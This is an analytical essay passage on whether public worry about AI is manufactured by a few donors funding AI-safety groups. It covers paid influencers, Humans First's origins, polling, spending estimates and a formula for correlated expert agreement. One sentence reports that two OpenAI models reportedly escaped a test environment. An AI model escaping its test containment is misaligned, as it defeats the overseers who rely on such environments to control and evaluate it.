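The influencer was probably paid, but this has not been proven. The client chooses which article to promote, but the influencer may well choose the words, because an influencer paid per click has reason to write whatever gets people to click. A client who pays a flat fee has more reason to specify the post. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *WIRED* report that marketing agencies have pitched influencers deals such as one for $5,000.

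Some of these influencers probably agreed with the articles they shared. But followers who saw dozens of accounts recommend the same few articles would have thought many people had independently found those articles interesting, so faked support is marked "probably" in the table even though the accounts belonged to real people.

Among groups that warn about AI, Humans First comes closest to fitting the accusation. It grew out of a project that the Center for AI Safety set up, and dozens of people from left and right attended its meeting in a New York church hall in March 2026. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran and Trump ally. Schachtel called it a regulatory programme in conservative packaging. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the group was separate from the Center before she joined and had taken no money from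 Moskovitz (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026).

Humans First has real supporters, and more than 60 named Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter on testing AI models. Nobody has shown that they were paid or insincere. But "grassroots" misleadingly describes a group that started as a national nonprofit's project, and the group could fix that by explaining its origins wherever it uses the word.

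### Would people worry anyway?

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited Weiss-Blatt's research and a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks saw the gap as evidence that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate.

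The poll can't show that, because China and the United States also differ in their governments, news media, job markets and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about a new technology.

Spending was also probably too small for funded media to explain the whole gap. The gap of 44 percentage points represents about 115 million American adults. The middle estimate of spending on AI risk communication in 2025 was $8.5 million, or about 7 cents for each of them. YouTube charges 3 cents for a 15-second promoted view, so that would buy about two views per person. The true exposure was higher, because donors also spent money in earlier years and people share videos for free. But two or three short videos would have to be extraordinarily persuasive to turn someone against AI.

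The public's specific fears about AI also help test the accusation. Weiss-Blatt quotes Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours saying in 2023 that "AI extinction fears have largely won the public debate". But The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the Seismic Foundation had found the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, likewise told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about".

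If funded warnings were the main cause of public worry, extinction would probably rank higher. Seismic markets AI safety, so it has an interest in showing that the public needs to hear more about extinction. The ranking doesn't rule out some donor influence, because FLI's 2026 advertisements are mostly about jobs and families. Someone who worries about losing a job may have seen one of those advertisements, read about layoffs, or had a manager who often talks about AI.

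AI companies have also given people reasons to worry. Fortune (2026) argued in April that the companies had made AI feel ubiquitous but had done much worse at making it feel worthwhile. It quoted a post by "Roon", widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the labs were using up public trust to score minor points against one another. In July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). News like that would alarm people even if no foundation paid for coverage of it.

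In the same month, the head of Archbridge, a research group that polls people about the American dream, said Americans were "increasingly pessimistic" about affordability and AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*. By then there was more AI risk media than a year earlier, but people were also using AI more and hearing more about its failures. A poll that records rising pessimism can't show how much each of these contributed.

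Pollsters could get closer to an answer by surveying the same people before and after an advertising campaign like FLI's, both in the states where it ran and in similar states where it didn't. This would measure the effect of one campaign, but not of years of videos and articles available everywhere.

### Many groups, few donors

The critics' best remaining argument is that a few donors can fund so many separate organisations that the organisations' agreement looks like independent confirmation, even if nobody lies or hides anything. Amuse on X's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It* makes a partisan version of this argument, calling Horizon the "structural twin" of Tarbell because Horizon places fellows in government and Tarbell places them in newsrooms.

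Going by Politico's reporting, a Senate aide in 2023 might have read the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, heard testimony from experts at RAND and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and then discussed the statement and testimony with a Horizon fellow in the next office. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million, RAND more than $15 million and CSET $97 million, and it also funded the fellow. CSET and RAND say that donors don't control their findings, but the aide may have counted these as four separate sources even though one funder had helped choose them all.

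Statisticians have a formula for how much such agreement is worth. If *n* groups each estimate a danger, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent groups. Ten groups whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. At 0.1 they are worth about five. Nobody knows the correlation for AI safety groups, and shared funding is only one possible cause of it. People who attend the same universities and read the same forums could make the same mistakes without sharing a donor.

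Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the network was "so homogenous in their ideology" and therefore better coordinated than groups concerned with civil rights. She worried that it would draw Congress's attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Her objection is stronger than Sacks's because it doesn't depend on the public being fooled. Lawmakers have limited time, and donors who fund many experts on one danger can influence how lawmakers use that time, even if every expert is honest.

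Defenders reply that shared funding is normal. Environmental groups, churches and free-market institutes often depend on the same few foundations, and other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for technology fellows in Congress. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026), who ran the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, argues against vetting journalism's donors for their politics. He says a newsroom that bans some donors raises doubts about whether it can cover those donors fairly, and may seem to endorse the donors it accepts. He would have accepted money from the Koch family, known for funding conservative causes.

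His view applies to both sides of the AI debate. Tofel reports that OpenAI has distributed $25 million in cash to American newsrooms, making it the leading corporate supporter of the country's journalism. Someone who thinks a shared funder discredits Tarbell's reporters would have to be just as suspicious of the newsrooms that took OpenAI's money. Tofel thinks OpenAI's role calls for caution, and he discloses that two of its intermediaries are occasional clients of his.

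Groups that share a funder also disagree in public. In November 2026, just before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement attacking the company, as it announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single network working for Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about current grantees, since Kremer says Moskovitz hadn't given the Center any money for several years.

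Agreement between groups doesn't prove that they coordinated. OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the company's subpoenas by saying it was suspicious that several organisations had opposed its restructuring after Elon Musk sued, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. But groups that worry about AI companies could each have read the plan and objected to it independently.

The strongest reply is that people can check the claims themselves. As Adelstein told Roytburg, the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". Anyone who doubts that OpenAI sent subpoenas to its critics can read them, whoever paid the reporter. The reply is weaker for forecasts, because nobody can look up the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Most people judge it partly by how many experts seem worried, so they would need to know how many of those experts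 have the same funder.
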